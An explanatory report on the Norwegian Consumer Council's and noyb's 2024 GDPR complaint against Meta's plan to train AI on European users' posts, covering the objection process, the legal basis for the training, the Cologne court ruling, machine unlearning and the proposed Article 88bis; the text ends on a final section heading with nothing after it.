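# The Norwegian Consumer Council's 2024 campaign against Meta training AI on user data

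## What did Meta plan to do with users' posts in 2024, and who could stop it?

In May 2024 Meta, the American company that owns Facebook and Instagram, told its European users that from 26 June it would train artificial intelligence on what they had posted, unless they objected. The Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet), a publicly funded consumer organisation, urged Norwegians to object. On 6 June it also filed a complaint with Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, jointly with noyb, a privacy group in Vienna that wrote the complaint. The two organisations argued that Meta's plan would break the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data. The GDPR also applies in Norway through the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement, which ties the country to the EU's single market. Meta paused the plan on 14 June 2024 and went ahead with an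 updated version on 27 May 2025.

### The notices and the purpose

Meta announced the plan on 22 May 2024 in a post on its website, *Bringing Generative AI Experiences to People in Europe*. The same day, it began notifying users in Europe, including the United Kingdom, through in-app messages and email. It had sent more than two billion of these notifications by 10 June, according to *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024), a longer defence of the plan by one of Meta's privacy policy directors.

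Meta told users in a short email, published by the technology news site 9to5Mac (2024), that it was getting ready to bring its AI features to their region. It said that it would rely on "legitimate interests" for using their information to "develop and improve AI at Meta", that they had a right to object, and that a new privacy policy would take effect on 26 June. The email did not mention posts, photos or training. The Norwegian version of the in-app notice was headed, roughly, "We are planning new AI features for you". Øyvind H. Kaldestad of the Consumer Council said in Digi.no's *Datatilsynet*, a news report from early June, that many people may have missed the notice.

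Meta wanted the material to train generative AI, software that produces text or images on request. Its two main products were Llama, a large language model that Meta releases openly, and Meta AI, the chat assistant built on it. Such models learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text. Fratta argued that without public posts from Europe, the models would handle the continent's regional languages, cultures and current topics of discussion poorly. He also pointed out that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data.

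According to the BBC's *Plans to use Facebook and Instagram posts to train AI criticised*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in February that the company's "unique data" would be key to its AI strategy, and he spoke of hundreds of billions of publicly shared images. Meta was already using public Facebook and Instagram posts for its AI products elsewhere in the world.

### Public posts, or nearly everything?

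Which data Meta would take was a matter of dispute from the start, partly because the company described them differently in different places.

Meta's most consistent claim was that it would use only what adults had chosen to make public. It told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead regulator in the EU, this in March 2024, according to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). The details changed, however. In a May statement to the Irish news site The Journal, printed in *Facebook will soon use your photos, posts and other info to train*, the DPC said Meta had promised to use posts but "not comments", only if they were public at the time of training, and nothing from the accounts of people under 18. Fratta's June post, however, listed public comments alongside public posts, photos and captions. Every version excluded private messages with friends and family. Meta expected to add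 people's conversations with its AI features, and their chats with businesses, later.

The Norwegian complaint by noyb (2024) interprets Meta's plan much more broadly. It starts from the new privacy policy and the accompanying information page, and gives less weight to what Meta had told journalists and regulators. In the policy, Meta listed developing "artificial intelligence technology" as a purpose, for its own products and for third parties. On the information page, Meta said it used information shared on its services, such as posts, photos and captions, and excluded only private messages with friends and family. noyb reasoned that Meta could use anything it had not excluded, including posts in closed groups, pictures shared with a few friends, likes, messages to businesses and the tracking data Meta collects on other websites. Meta had also set no limit on the age of the data, so it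 could use data going back to 2007, including data from abandoned accounts.

noyb did not invent the gap in the wording. Wolters Kluwer's *Meta's AI Arriving in Europe* (2024), a legal commentary, likewise found private messages to be the only explicit exclusion. But a company that reserves a wide permission does not necessarily intend to use all of it, and here the evidence is on Meta's side. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024) is a useful check, because this German regulator was no friend of the plan: it advised users to object and called Meta "very vague" about the technology. It nevertheless described the data as public posts, comments and photos. When Meta went ahead a year later, the DPC stated that private posts were outside the scope. noyb's claim that the data were largely non-public therefore looks wrong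 as a forecast. As a criticism of the paperwork it has more force, since users in June 2024 had to take the limit on trust from Meta's announcements.

Kaldestad of the Consumer Council said that Meta was giving itself access to material that users had originally understood as closed and private, some of it more than 15 years old. In his view, this made the plan very different from OpenAI's and Google's scraping of the open web. His argument depends on what people believed when they posted, so it can hold even if Meta used only public content. For example, someone may have posted party pictures in 2009 intending them for forty friends, but under a setting that let anyone see them.

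Kaldestad's point about the age of the posts is easy to support. Meta announced no cut-off date, and Tobias Judin, who heads Datatilsynet's international section, said in Digi.no's *Datatilsynet bekymret over Meta-trening av KI-modeller i Europa* that the 2025 version also covered old posts. His point about privacy is harder to assess. Many people may well have misjudged who could see their posts, but Kaldestad gave no figures. If he meant posts that users had restricted to friends, Meta's statements to the DPC contradict him.

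Even the narrow version of the plan could affect people who had posted nothing. The BBC noted that Meta might still use information about someone who had objected or had no account, for example if they appeared in a picture another user had shared publicly. Judin raised the same problem about children in 2025. Meta left out minors' accounts, but this did not exclude public photos of children in their parents' accounts.

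### Consent, legitimate interest and the right to object

Under the GDPR, an organisation may use personal data only if it has one of the six legal grounds listed in Article 6(1). Two of them matter here.

The first is consent, which means the organisation must ask for and get a person's agreement before using their data. This is called opt-in because silence counts as refusal.

Legitimate interest, the legal ground in Article 6(1)(f), allows an organisation to use personal data without asking the person. The organisation must have a lawful interest and need the data to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest. The organisation first assesses this itself, but a regulator or court may later overrule it. The usual example is security cameras, which noyb also mentions in its complaint. A shopkeeper can film the entrance without asking every customer for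 permission, because she wants to deter thieves, can hardly do so without the footage, and does customers little harm if she deletes it after a few days. She would usually have to ask before putting a customer's face from the footage on an advertising poster.

Article 21 of the GDPR gave users the right to object to Meta's use of their data on grounds relating to their own situation. Meta then had to stop using the data unless it could show compelling reasons to continue. Meta provided an online form for objections, and the form's design was itself disputed. In its policy, Meta reserved the right to refuse an objection on compelling grounds, but Fratta wrote that the company was honouring all objections from Europeans.

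If Meta had relied on consent, it would have needed a yes from each of its users in the EU and the EEA, a group noyb put at about 400 million people. Meta instead chose legitimate interest, which would let it use the public posts of anyone who did nothing, including people who had overlooked the notice, had not understood it, or had not opened Facebook for years. The Consumer Council and noyb denied that legitimate interest allowed this.

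Meta would use people's posts by default, so anyone who minded had, in practice, until 26 June to object. Fratta promised that if a person objected before training began, Meta would keep their data out of the current round and all later ones. A later objection would apply only from the time it was made. The Hamburg regulator warned users that the training of a large language model cannot simply be reversed, and Kaldestad said much the same in Norway.

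### Why a Norwegian complaint goes to Dublin

Neither of the organisations behind the complaint could order Meta to do anything. The Consumer Council can advise the public, campaign and complain, but it cannot fine a company. In a letter to Meta in May 2025, the Norwegian Consumer Council (2025) left open the possibility that it or other consumer associations would go to court. noyb, led by the lawyer and activist Max Schrems, specialises in GDPR complaints and represents individual users in them. On 6 June 2024 it filed complaints in eleven countries. In a press release that day, noyb (2024) said its actions against Meta had resulted in regulators imposing more than €1.5 billion in fines.

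Datatilsynet enforces the GDPR in Norway, and under the regulation it can investigate companies, order them to stop and fine them. Two days before the complaint arrived, it had called the legality of Meta's plan doubtful. It had also published a guide to objecting and said it had the tools to stop Meta if the practice turned out to be illegal, according to the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Legal complaint against Metas use of personal content for AI training* (2024).

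However, Datatilsynet does not normally decide alone in cases involving a company like Meta. DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Norway* explains that an organisation handling data across borders answers first to the authority in the country of its main European establishment, known as the lead supervisory authority. Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin, so its lead authority is the DPC. The DPC must cooperate with the other authorities concerned, which keep the right to deal with a matter that substantially affects people only in their own country. That exception did not apply because Meta's plan was the same from Portugal to Norway. Datatilsynet therefore passed the complaint to the DPC, and noyb learned of this on 2 September 2024, according to its case page, *C081-01 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* (2024).

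The advantage of this arrangement is that the DPC could suspend or forbid the training for the entire EU and EEA, as the Hamburg regulator pointed out, and Meta would not face thirty different rulings. But it also means that a great deal depends on one office, and noyb had no confidence in it. In its complaint, noyb accused the DPC of having agreed to the plan beforehand and counted eight earlier cases in which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the national authorities, had forced the Irish regulator to do its duty. The DPC, however, told The Journal that Meta had delayed the launch because of the regulator's enquiries, and had added notices, an objection form and four weeks between notice and training. But the DPC also considered in May that Meta had "addressed" its enquiries, and its statement did not suggest that it was about to intervene again.

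### The urgency procedure

Article 66 of the GDPR lets a national authority temporarily bypass the lead authority. If the national authority finds that the circumstances are exceptional and that it must act urgently to protect people's rights, it can order provisional measures immediately, without the usual cooperation procedure. These measures apply only on its own territory and last three months at most. If it wants measures that are permanent or that apply in other countries, it can ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision.

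Datatilsynet had used this route against Meta before. In July 2023 it imposed a three-month ban in Norway on advertising based on tracking users' behaviour on Facebook and Instagram, and in August it began fining Meta one million kroner a day for ignoring the ban (International IDEA, *Data protection watchdog fines Meta over behavioural advertising*, 2023). On 29 February 2024 the Consumer Council and seven sister organisations in other countries filed their own complaints about Meta's tracking (Norwegian Consumer Council, 2024).

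The advertising case went through the full procedure, and at Datatilsynet's request the EDPB instructed the DPC on 27 October 2023 to impose a ban across the EEA, according to EFDPO's *EDPB Urgent Binding Decision on processing of personal data for behavioural advertising* (2023). A commentator in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Norwegian Decision Banning Behavioral Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* called Norway's original ban a misuse of a procedure that the law reserves for exceptional cases.

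The complaint of June 2024 asked Datatilsynet to use the same procedure again. noyb argued that the case was exceptional because fewer than three weeks remained before training was due to start and because, by Meta's own account, a later objection would not undo the training. It weighed this against the harm to Meta from a temporary stop, which would be a three-month delay if the authorities later found the plan lawful.

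## What did the Consumer Council do, and was it right about the objection form?

Meta's announcement of 22 May 2024 caused little stir in Norway for about two weeks. Then people began contacting Datatilsynet in large numbers. Guro Skåltveit, a communications director there, told Digi.no that the advice service had been under heavy pressure that day and that enquiries were still increasing. She said the Norwegian people were "boiling", had only just understood that the plan affected them, and did not know how to object. Kaldestad said the Consumer Council had also heard from quite a lot of worried users, which did not surprise him because very many people found the plan "creepy". Neither he nor Skåltveit gave a figure. In Germany, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection also reported numerous enquiries.

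The Council advised people to object before 26 June and referred them to Datatilsynet's guide, which explained how to do so on Facebook and Instagram. Kaldestad's argument for objecting relied very little on law. He said that everyone has posted things they would not put online today.

On 6 June the Council published a statement and filed the joint complaint with noyb. In the statement, Inger Lise Blyverket, the Council's executive director, said that Meta had no valid legal basis for the training and had also breached the GDPR by making it hard to opt out. She called the matter urgent because the training was irreversible. She said few people could have expected Meta to train AI on their pictures of children, parties and holidays. She reminded readers of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, and of Meta's earlier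 use of photos to develop facial recognition.

noyb brought the Norwegian complaint on behalf of an individual user. Besides the temporary stop, it asked Datatilsynet for a full investigation and for a ban on using the data without opt-in consent.

The Council sent people to a form that it also condemned. It said Meta had made the process "deliberately cumbersome" through vague wording and deceptive design, meaning interface choices that steer people away from what they would otherwise choose. This matters legally because Article 12 of the GDPR requires companies to "facilitate" the use of people's rights, including the right to object. But the Council did not list the design tricks or publish any tests of its own, so its charge depends on the complaint, in which noyb documented the route to the form.

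### From the email to the form

noyb started with the email. The English subject line was "We're updating our Privacy Policy as we expand AI at Meta". Open Rights Group (2024), a British digital rights organisation that used much of noyb's text in a complaint to the UK regulator, pointed out that most email programs would cut this off after the word "Privacy". In a heading of the Norwegian complaint, noyb went further and wrote that the subject line gave "no hint on AI". That is wrong, since AI is in it. The fairer criticism is that many people would see only the dull half of the line, and that even the full line did not mention a right to object.

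The email linked to the objection form in ordinary running text. In the German version of its complaint, noyb objected that companies normally use such links for further information and use buttons when they want people to do something. Meta put large blue buttons in other emails, such as one asking users to agree to its rules against discrimination. Bodoky (2024) had made a similar criticism on 3 June, before noyb filed anything, in *Meta wants to feed its AI with your data*, a guide for the Swiss online retailer Digitec. He found no call to action in the email and guessed that Meta hoped people would ignore it.

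Some users may not have received this email. Euroconsumers (2024), a group of consumer organisations whose Belgian and Spanish members filed their own complaints, wrote that users got no email, only a notification that was easy to ignore.

Users who clicked the link without being logged in landed on a login page. This happened even with the link to Meta's general information about AI, which anyone could otherwise read without an account. noyb found this hard to excuse because the links were personalised and already contained the user's email address. Meta could have used them for a one-click objection, like the "unsubscribe" link in a newsletter. Instead, users had to find their password, which many never otherwise needed because they always opened Facebook in the app.

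There is a reasonable case for requiring a login, since it confirms that the person objecting owns the account. noyb replied that Meta already trusted the user's email address enough to send new passwords to it. That seems a good answer, particularly as a mistaken objection would do the account holder little harm.

After logging in, users landed on their Facebook newsfeed instead of the form. They had to return to the email and click the link again. noyb wrote in the German version that tests with other users had confirmed this.

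Datatilsynet's experience fits this account. Skåltveit said that many people had tried to reach the forms and got an error message they did not understand. Many of them, she said, were not logged in to Facebook or Instagram in the browser they were using. According to noyb, logged-out users saw a message that the form was "only available to people in certain regions who have an active Instagram account" and that they should log in and try again. If this was the message that puzzled people, a Norwegian who used Instagram every day in the app could have concluded from it that Norway was not one of the regions. Skåltveit advised people to check the browser or ask someone to help them. If that failed, they had to contact Meta, because Datatilsynet could not help.

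People could also look for the form without the email. According to Bodoky, Instagram users had to open their profile and then the menu, scroll to the bottom, choose "About" and then the privacy policy, and pick the second of two links about objecting, because the first only led to more information. He thought Meta had hidden the form very well. Euroconsumers counted at least seven steps in the Facebook app before the form, including leaving the app and coming back, and its members ran into several bugs on the way.

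The form required users to give their country, their email address and an explanation of how the processing affected them. noyb argued that Meta already knew the first two, because it assigns every account to a jurisdiction and had just written to that email address. The explanation was harder to provide. noyb conceded that Article 21 lets a company ask for grounds, but most people do not know what would count as one. Meta had not published its own weighing of interests, so even a lawyer could not tell which arguments it had already considered. Bodoky gave his readers a sentence about copyright to paste in. They then had to enter a code that Meta sent by email.

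In total, noyb counted eleven steps. The full list, which Open Rights Group printed, is less damning than it sounds because it includes opening the email, reading it and waiting for Meta's review. It marks five steps as unnecessary: the login, the second click and the three fields. According to Data Phoenix's *Meta expressed its disappointment at having to pause training*, Meta claimed that users could reach the form in three clicks and had few fields to fill in. The two counts are compatible, because someone already logged in, in the right browser, would have skipped the worst part of noyb's route.

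Meta had a separate form for personal data that it obtained from outside its own services, such as text from public websites or licensed datasets. noyb found the link to it three paragraphs from the end of the long information page. To use this form, a person had to find their own data in the output of one of Meta's AI systems, upload a screenshot and explain the concern. According to the legal commentary published by Wolters Kluwer, Meta also wanted the prompts that had produced the result. The form applied only to what a finished model had already produced, so nobody could use it to keep their data out of training. It was also of little practical use to Norwegians in June 2024, when Meta had not yet brought its AI assistant to Europe. noyb's criticism that this form was "basically useless" seems justified.

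### What happened after people pressed "submit"

noyb tested the review by entering phrases such as "no reasons given" in the field for reasons. Meta approved these objections within 50 seconds. Open Rights Group got the same result, also within 50 seconds, with a generically worded reason. The legal scholar who wrote the Wolters Kluwer commentary found that Meta accepted objections without any explanation, and generally confirmed them by email within a few seconds.

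noyb inferred that Meta's review was fake. If Meta approved everything automatically, it did not need the reasons, and a single click would have been enough. In noyb's view, the field therefore served only to put people off.

The first part of this inference is convincing. No employee could have weighed a person's circumstances against Meta's interests in 50 seconds, millions of times, and "no reasons given" describes no circumstances to weigh. noyb also wrote that there were no public reports of refusals. Bodoky had told his readers what to do if Meta rejected their objection, but he attributed rejections to technical errors and did not describe a case.

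The conclusion about Meta's purpose is weaker. Automatic approval was the best outcome for anyone who objected, since a real review would have meant that Meta refused some people. Meta may have asked for reasons because the law let it, then decided that checking them was not worth the trouble. Whatever Meta intended, the field could still have deterred users who did not know that any answer would do. Meta had reserved the right to refuse objections, so it was natural to think the answer mattered. Anyone the field did deter never submitted the form, and so does not appear in anyone's test.

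The best evidence in Meta's favour comes from Skåltveit, who filled in both forms herself and found it "super easy". It took her one minute, and 30 seconds later Meta told her that it had accepted her objections. She said the process runs smoothly when it works. She had no reason to flatter Meta, as her own authority had just called the plan's legality doubtful. However, she worked for the office that had written the guide, and she evidently knew which browser to use. Her minute is a fair measure of the form itself, but it leaves out the time a less prepared user would have spent getting to it.

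### How many people got that far?

Nobody outside Meta seems to know how many people opened its notifications, reached the form or objected. Meta sent two billion notifications, several for each of its users in the EU, the EEA and the UK, but it does not appear to have published those figures. Datatilsynet and the Consumer Council could only report on the people who contacted them, and people who got stuck had more reason to do that than people who finished quickly.

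The nearest thing to a measurement is a survey published in August 2025, after Meta had resumed the plan and notified users again. noyb (2025) commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany, and 27% had not heard of Meta's plans at all. Only 40% of Instagram users remembered the in-app notification, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Users aged 16 to 30 were the least likely to remember Meta informing them, at 21%, compared with 48% of those over 60.

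noyb concluded that fewer than half of users had seen the warnings. This goes too far, since people forget notices that they have seen, especially dull ones. noyb also applied the 27% to at least 274 million users in the EU and arrived at 68.5 million people who had never heard of the change, which assumes that users everywhere resemble those in Germany. Nor do the figures apply directly to Norway in June 2024. By 2025, the dispute had been in the news for a year, which should have raised awareness. But Norway's public reaction in 2024 was unusually strong, and that may have had a similar effect there.

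Even with these reservations, the survey gives some support to the Council's complaint about the process as a whole. Far more people had heard of the plan than remembered Meta telling them about it, so many must have learned of it elsewhere or forgotten Meta's notice. Only 7% said they wanted Meta to use their data for AI training, though some of the other 93% may have been indifferent rather than opposed. noyb did not report how many had objected, a figure needed to tell whether the process was stopping people who wanted to opt out.

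### Was the difficulty deliberate?

The Council and noyb both said that Meta had deliberately made objecting difficult. Max Schrems said in noyb's press release that Meta had built in "tons of little distractions" so that only a tiny number of users would object. In the complaints, noyb was sometimes more careful, writing that each required field "seems to have the sole purpose" of discouraging people. But in the Irish version, filed the same day as the Norwegian one, noyb (2024) also said outright that Meta had "deliberately" made the form harder to reach than necessary.

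Meta had a motive to make objecting difficult. Every objection removed data that it wanted, and under an opt-out system it kept the data of everyone who gave up halfway. It also had the skill to do better. When it emailed users asking them to accept its guidelines, it put a blue button under the request, so it had thought about how to get people to click. It is hard to believe that nobody at Meta noticed that the email about the right to object had no button.

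Other parts of the route look more like poor workmanship. Websites often fail to return visitors to the page they wanted after a login, and the detour through the newsfeed may have been a fault of this kind. Euroconsumers itself described what its members found as "bugs and glitches". Meta had also built the objection process while answering questions from the DPC, and Fratta maintained that its controls were easier to use than those of many competitors who had trained on similar data. That may well be true, but a company can offer an easier opt-out than its rivals and still fall short of what Article 12 requires.

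The Council had good grounds for calling the process cumbersome, at least for people who came from the email without being logged in. It also presented as fact that Meta had made the process cumbersome "deliberately", but this was an inference from Meta's motive and the design. No internal document or statement by a Meta employee has settled the question. The inference is most plausible for the email and for the field asking for reasons. Meta later showed that it could do without those reasons, since giving them was optional in the 2025 form, according to the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025).

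## Did Meta need users' consent?

The Consumer Council and noyb argued that Meta had to ask people before using their posts, so a better objection form would not have satisfied them. Meta relied on legitimate interest instead of consent. The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation of the GDPR is final, applies this ground as a three-step test of interest, necessity and balance. If Meta failed any step, it would in practice have needed consent.

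noyb argued that Meta failed all three, and set out its reasons most fully in the legal part of the complaints of 6 June 2024. The most detailed answer came from Germany a year later. On 23 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop the updated plan, four days before training began. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer organisation that had asked for the injunction, published the judgment. The court dealt with a narrower plan than the one noyb had attacked. It covered only public material from the accounts of adults and institutions, and Meta had promised to remove some identifying details before training.

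### A purpose or only a tool?

In its 2024 privacy policy, Meta described its interest as "To develop and improve artificial intelligence technology". noyb replied that this was a tool, not a purpose. It was like claiming an interest in storing data in a database, which nobody could weigh against users' rights without knowing what the database was for. AI technology could mean a photo filter, a system for catching bots or one that rates people's credit, and users would feel very differently about each.

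noyb also argued that the interests named in the GDPR's preamble are mostly defensive, such as preventing fraud, and that making money is not a legitimate interest in itself. This part of the complaint has aged badly. The same preamble mentions direct marketing, which is hardly defensive. In October 2024 the Court of Justice held in case C-621/22 that commercial interests can count.

The point about vagueness was stronger, because the Court of Justice requires an interest to be clear, precise and real. In the Cologne case, Meta described an assistant that would answer questions in chats, help people plan a holiday, draft texts and create images and audio, all adapted to regional customs. The judges found this specific enough, and Meta could have written much the same in its privacy policy in May 2024. noyb had found a real fault in the policy, but Meta could correct it by adding a few paragraphs,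 without asking anyone for consent.

### How much data does a chatbot need?

At the second step, a company must show that it could not achieve its aim just as effectively in a way that intrudes less on people's privacy. noyb objected that Meta had set no limit on the age of the data and had not promised to anonymize it. It added that other companies had built AI with far less data, and that some kinds of AI do not learn from past data at all. The last argument is weak because the existence of such AI does not show that anyone could build a chatbot that writes natural Norwegian without a great deal of Norwegian text.

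Meta's argument about European languages and culture is strongest on the question of whether it had an alternative. In Cologne, the company maintained that it had no equally good one. Verbraucherzentrale NRW suggested anonymised data, artificially generated data, or only people's conversations with Meta's AI. It also argued that Meta had to justify every item of data. The judges replied that nobody could do this, and that requiring it would make legitimate interest useless for training AI. They saw no sufficiently reliable alternative. They thought scraping the open web would intrude more, because people would lose the protections Meta offered, and would not supply the same regional material.

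At the hearing, the Hamburg data protection commissioner also accepted that Meta needed the data in principle, but he had doubts about details such as number plates and credit card numbers.

The language argument is probably stronger in Norway than in Germany, because there is much less Norwegian text for a model to learn from. It is less persuasive as a reason to use holiday photos, or everything people have posted since 2007.

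Meta could have asked for consent instead, but very few users in noyb's German survey wanted it to train AI on their data. Posts from so few people would not be an adequate substitute for posts from all users, which supports Meta's case at the second step. But the survey also weakens that case at the third step, where users' wishes and expectations matter.

### The advertising ruling

noyb called the existing case law "crystal clear". It meant case C-252/21, decided in July 2023, which arose from the German competition authority's proceedings against Facebook. The Court of Justice held that Meta could not rely on legitimate interest for personalised advertising. Although Facebook is free, the judges said, its users cannot reasonably expect it to use their data in this way without their consent, and their rights therefore override Meta's interest.

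noyb argued that the same must apply all the more to AI. People at least knew that Facebook lived off advertising. If they could not be expected to foresee personalised advertising, they could hardly have foreseen in 2007 that their posts would train AI in 2024.

That is a good argument about expectations, but the Court had also stressed how extensive Meta's tracking was and how it affected people. For advertising, Meta profiles a person, partly from what she does on other websites, and uses the profile to influence her. Training intrudes less on her, even if the later uses of the model are harder to foresee, because Meta mixes her public post with an enormous number of others and has no particular interest in who wrote it.

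C-252/21 therefore supplies the test and supports noyb on one part of it, but does not settle the question of AI training. The judgment would have been a much closer match if Meta had taken all the data noyb feared it would, including data from closed groups and tracking data from other websites.

### What could people expect?

The third step depends mainly on what people could reasonably expect when they shared their data, and on how the new use affects them. The Cologne court largely agreed with noyb about expectations. For a long time, most people did not know that AI needed training on large amounts of data, and social networks often offered protection against scraping. The judges held that users had to expect AI training only for material posted from 26 June 2024, the starting date of Meta's abandoned first plan. The Hamburg commissioner preferred 27 May 2025. People posted most of the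 archive before either date, when they had no reason to expect AI training.

Meta argued that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data, but the judges refused to infer people's expectations from industry practices that might be abusive. Meta also said it was more open than its competitors. That counts in its favour on transparency, but a notice sent in 2024 cannot change what people expected in 2009.

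Even so, the court also decided for Meta on the older posts. Anyone could already read them and find them with a search engine, so training was unlikely to cause much new harm to a person's job or social life. Users could also make their posts private or object. The judges gave Meta's interest added weight because lawmakers had written in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, that Europe should take a leading role in trustworthy AI.

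noyb had compared the plan with laws requiring companies to store records of everyone's calls and messages. The Court of Justice had ruled against such laws even though they served to fight crime, so how could a chatbot justify using far more data? The comparison is less convincing for public posts, because those laws covered private communications.

The court's reasoning depends heavily on the right to object, which is of little use to someone who abandoned her account in 2012 and never saw the notice. The judges found that the 2025 form was simple and that about six weeks was long enough to object. They relied on a screenshot of the form and a sworn statement that Meta's objection routes worked, apart from the usual errors. These findings do not automatically apply to the more cumbersome 2024 process. The Consumer Council's criticism of the form therefore also matters for consent, because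 the case for not asking people to opt in is weaker when opting out is harder.

### Posts about other people

The court acknowledged that people mentioned in someone else's public posts could not protect themselves if the account holder did nothing. For example, if a woman wrote publicly in 2012 that her brother suffered from depression, he could not object on her behalf, and he may not have an account himself. Nobody could object for the accounts of schools and kindergartens either, although these may contain pictures of children. The judges still considered the intrusion fairly small, partly because a detail that appears only once is likely to disappear in the mass of training data.

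Information about his depression is also sensitive data. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data about health, religion, political opinions and other sensitive matters unless an exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. In C-252/21, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the ban covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. noyb wrote that Meta had said it could not tell the two apart.

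There is an exception for information that people have clearly made public themselves. The woman could make her own illness public in this way, but not her brother's. The Cologne court accepted that, and was certain that the training data would contain sensitive information.

The court still allowed the training, by analogy with a 2019 ruling on search engines (case C-136/17). Under that ruling, a search engine operator has to apply the ban on processing sensitive data only after the person concerned asks it to remove something. The judges thought the same should hold for AI training if the company is not looking for sensitive data. They reasoned that otherwise nobody could train generative AI on large amounts of data in Europe, which lawmakers could not have wanted.

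This is the least convincing part of the judgment. A search engine can remove a link on request, but Meta cannot easily remove information about the brother's depression from a finished model, and he would first have to discover it was there. The judges recognised that data can be deleted later only to a limited extent. They also said that a court hearing the full case would have to consider asking the Court of Justice about their interpretation.

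### Can a trained model forget?

The Consumer Council had called the matter urgent because training was irreversible. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and training changes them slightly in response to each piece of text. Meta can delete a post from its training data, but the finished model has no separate entry for that post. The post's influence is spread over numbers that millions of other posts have also changed. The model may still reproduce some of the post's text, especially if that text appeared many times in the training data.

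Training a new model from scratch without a person's posts would remove their influence, but doing this for every objection is far too expensive. Researchers are also developing machine unlearning methods, which adjust an existing model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on certain material. These methods can stop a model from reproducing a particular text, but it is much harder to show that none of the material remains, and further training sometimes brings it back.

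Meta said in 2024 that objections would apply "going forward", meaning it would leave a person's data out of later training but not change existing models. noyb argued that this reduced the right to be forgotten to a right not to have even more data used. It cited a 2023 ruling that the German credit agency SCHUFA had to delete information about people's debts once a public register had done so. But SCHUFA had a record about each person that it could find and erase, which a model does not have.

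At the hearing in Cologne, Meta promised not to use such data again in future training, so that the information would gradually fade from its models. The judges said that the difficulty of deletion clearly called a central right into question, but that this promise reduced the risk of permanent harm. The promise helps only if Meta replaces its models, and it doesn't cover copies of an openly released model that others have already downloaded, because Meta cannot recall them.

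The Consumer Council's warning was therefore sound advice for someone deciding whether to object in June 2024, but it was a little too absolute as a technical statement. A data protection expert at the German organisation was more careful in 2025, saying that once data have gone into AI, it is "very difficult to retrieve" them (quoted in noyb, 2025).

### How much have the institutions settled?

Ireland's DPC asked the EDPB in September 2024 for a common European position on AI models, and the board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December. The opinion accepted that legitimate interest can be a legal ground for training AI on personal data, which weakens noyb's position on the first step. It left the other steps to be judged case by case and did not approve Meta's plan. According to the Cologne judgment, the board wanted companies to consider anonymised or artificial data. To judge what people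 could expect, it looked at whether their data were public, which privacy settings they had, and what relationship they had with the company.

The Cologne court did apply the test to Meta, but only in an urgent procedure. It examined the case summarily, and Meta had to show only that its factual claims were somewhat more likely than not. The judges could not refer questions to the Court of Justice. They considered only posts by users and institutions, not people's conversations with Meta's AI, because the consumer organisation had limited its application in this way.

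The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the dismissal convincing, and another firm, Loschelder (2025), noted that the judgment was final. The ruling ended the urgent case but did not bind Datatilsynet or a Norwegian court. The judges had also cited the Hamburg commissioner's agreement on several points, even though he had opened urgent proceedings to stop the training in Germany for at least three months, according to press reports cited by Taylor Wessing (2025).

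As the law stands, Meta probably did not need consent to use public posts in which people wrote about themselves, provided they had a workable way to refuse. This is much less certain for sensitive information about other people. It is also less certain for the 2024 plan, which had a vaguer purpose and a worse objection process than the plan the Cologne court examined.

### The proposed Article 88bis

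EU lawmakers may now settle part of the dispute by changing the GDPR. The European Commission proposed an explicit rule that companies may rely on legitimate interest for AI, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, considered this rule unnecessary. If lawmakers kept it, they wanted more clarity on the balancing of interests and the right to object, according to a conference summary, *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

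The member states also opposed the new article at first, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April. But Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* that by 21 May a new draft again allowed AI developers to rely on legitimate interest.

On 21 October 2026 the governments announced their agreed position in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position includes the rule as Article 88bis. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German analysis of the text, explains that companies could use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. They would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights and respect objections. Training material could contain sensitive data only incidentally. A company that found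 such data would have to delete them or, if technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

Two days later, in noyb's *AI* (2026), Max Schrems called the agreement a "digital expropriation of Europeans". noyb objected that the safeguards the text mentions already apply under the GDPR, which is a fair point about the right to object. It also objected that the text would automatically give companies an overriding interest. That seems exaggerated if KIberblick is right that the balancing test remains, but the rule would still make it very hard to argue that developing AI is not a legitimate interest at all. The provision on sensitive data would also give companies a much firmer basis for using such data than the Cologne court's analogy with search engines.

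The Irish minister Helen McEntee defended the package as "maintaining high standards for data privacy", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). noyb counted Germany among the supporters, but KIberblick, citing the news site netzpolitik.org, reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia had voted against it. The German government's main concern was protecting trade secrets.

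Article 88bis is still only part of a negotiating position. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and Parliament and the Council must then agree on a text with the Commission's help. Norway would also have to incorporate the change into the EEA Agreement before it applied there.

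## Why did Meta pause, why did it resume, and what became of the complaint?

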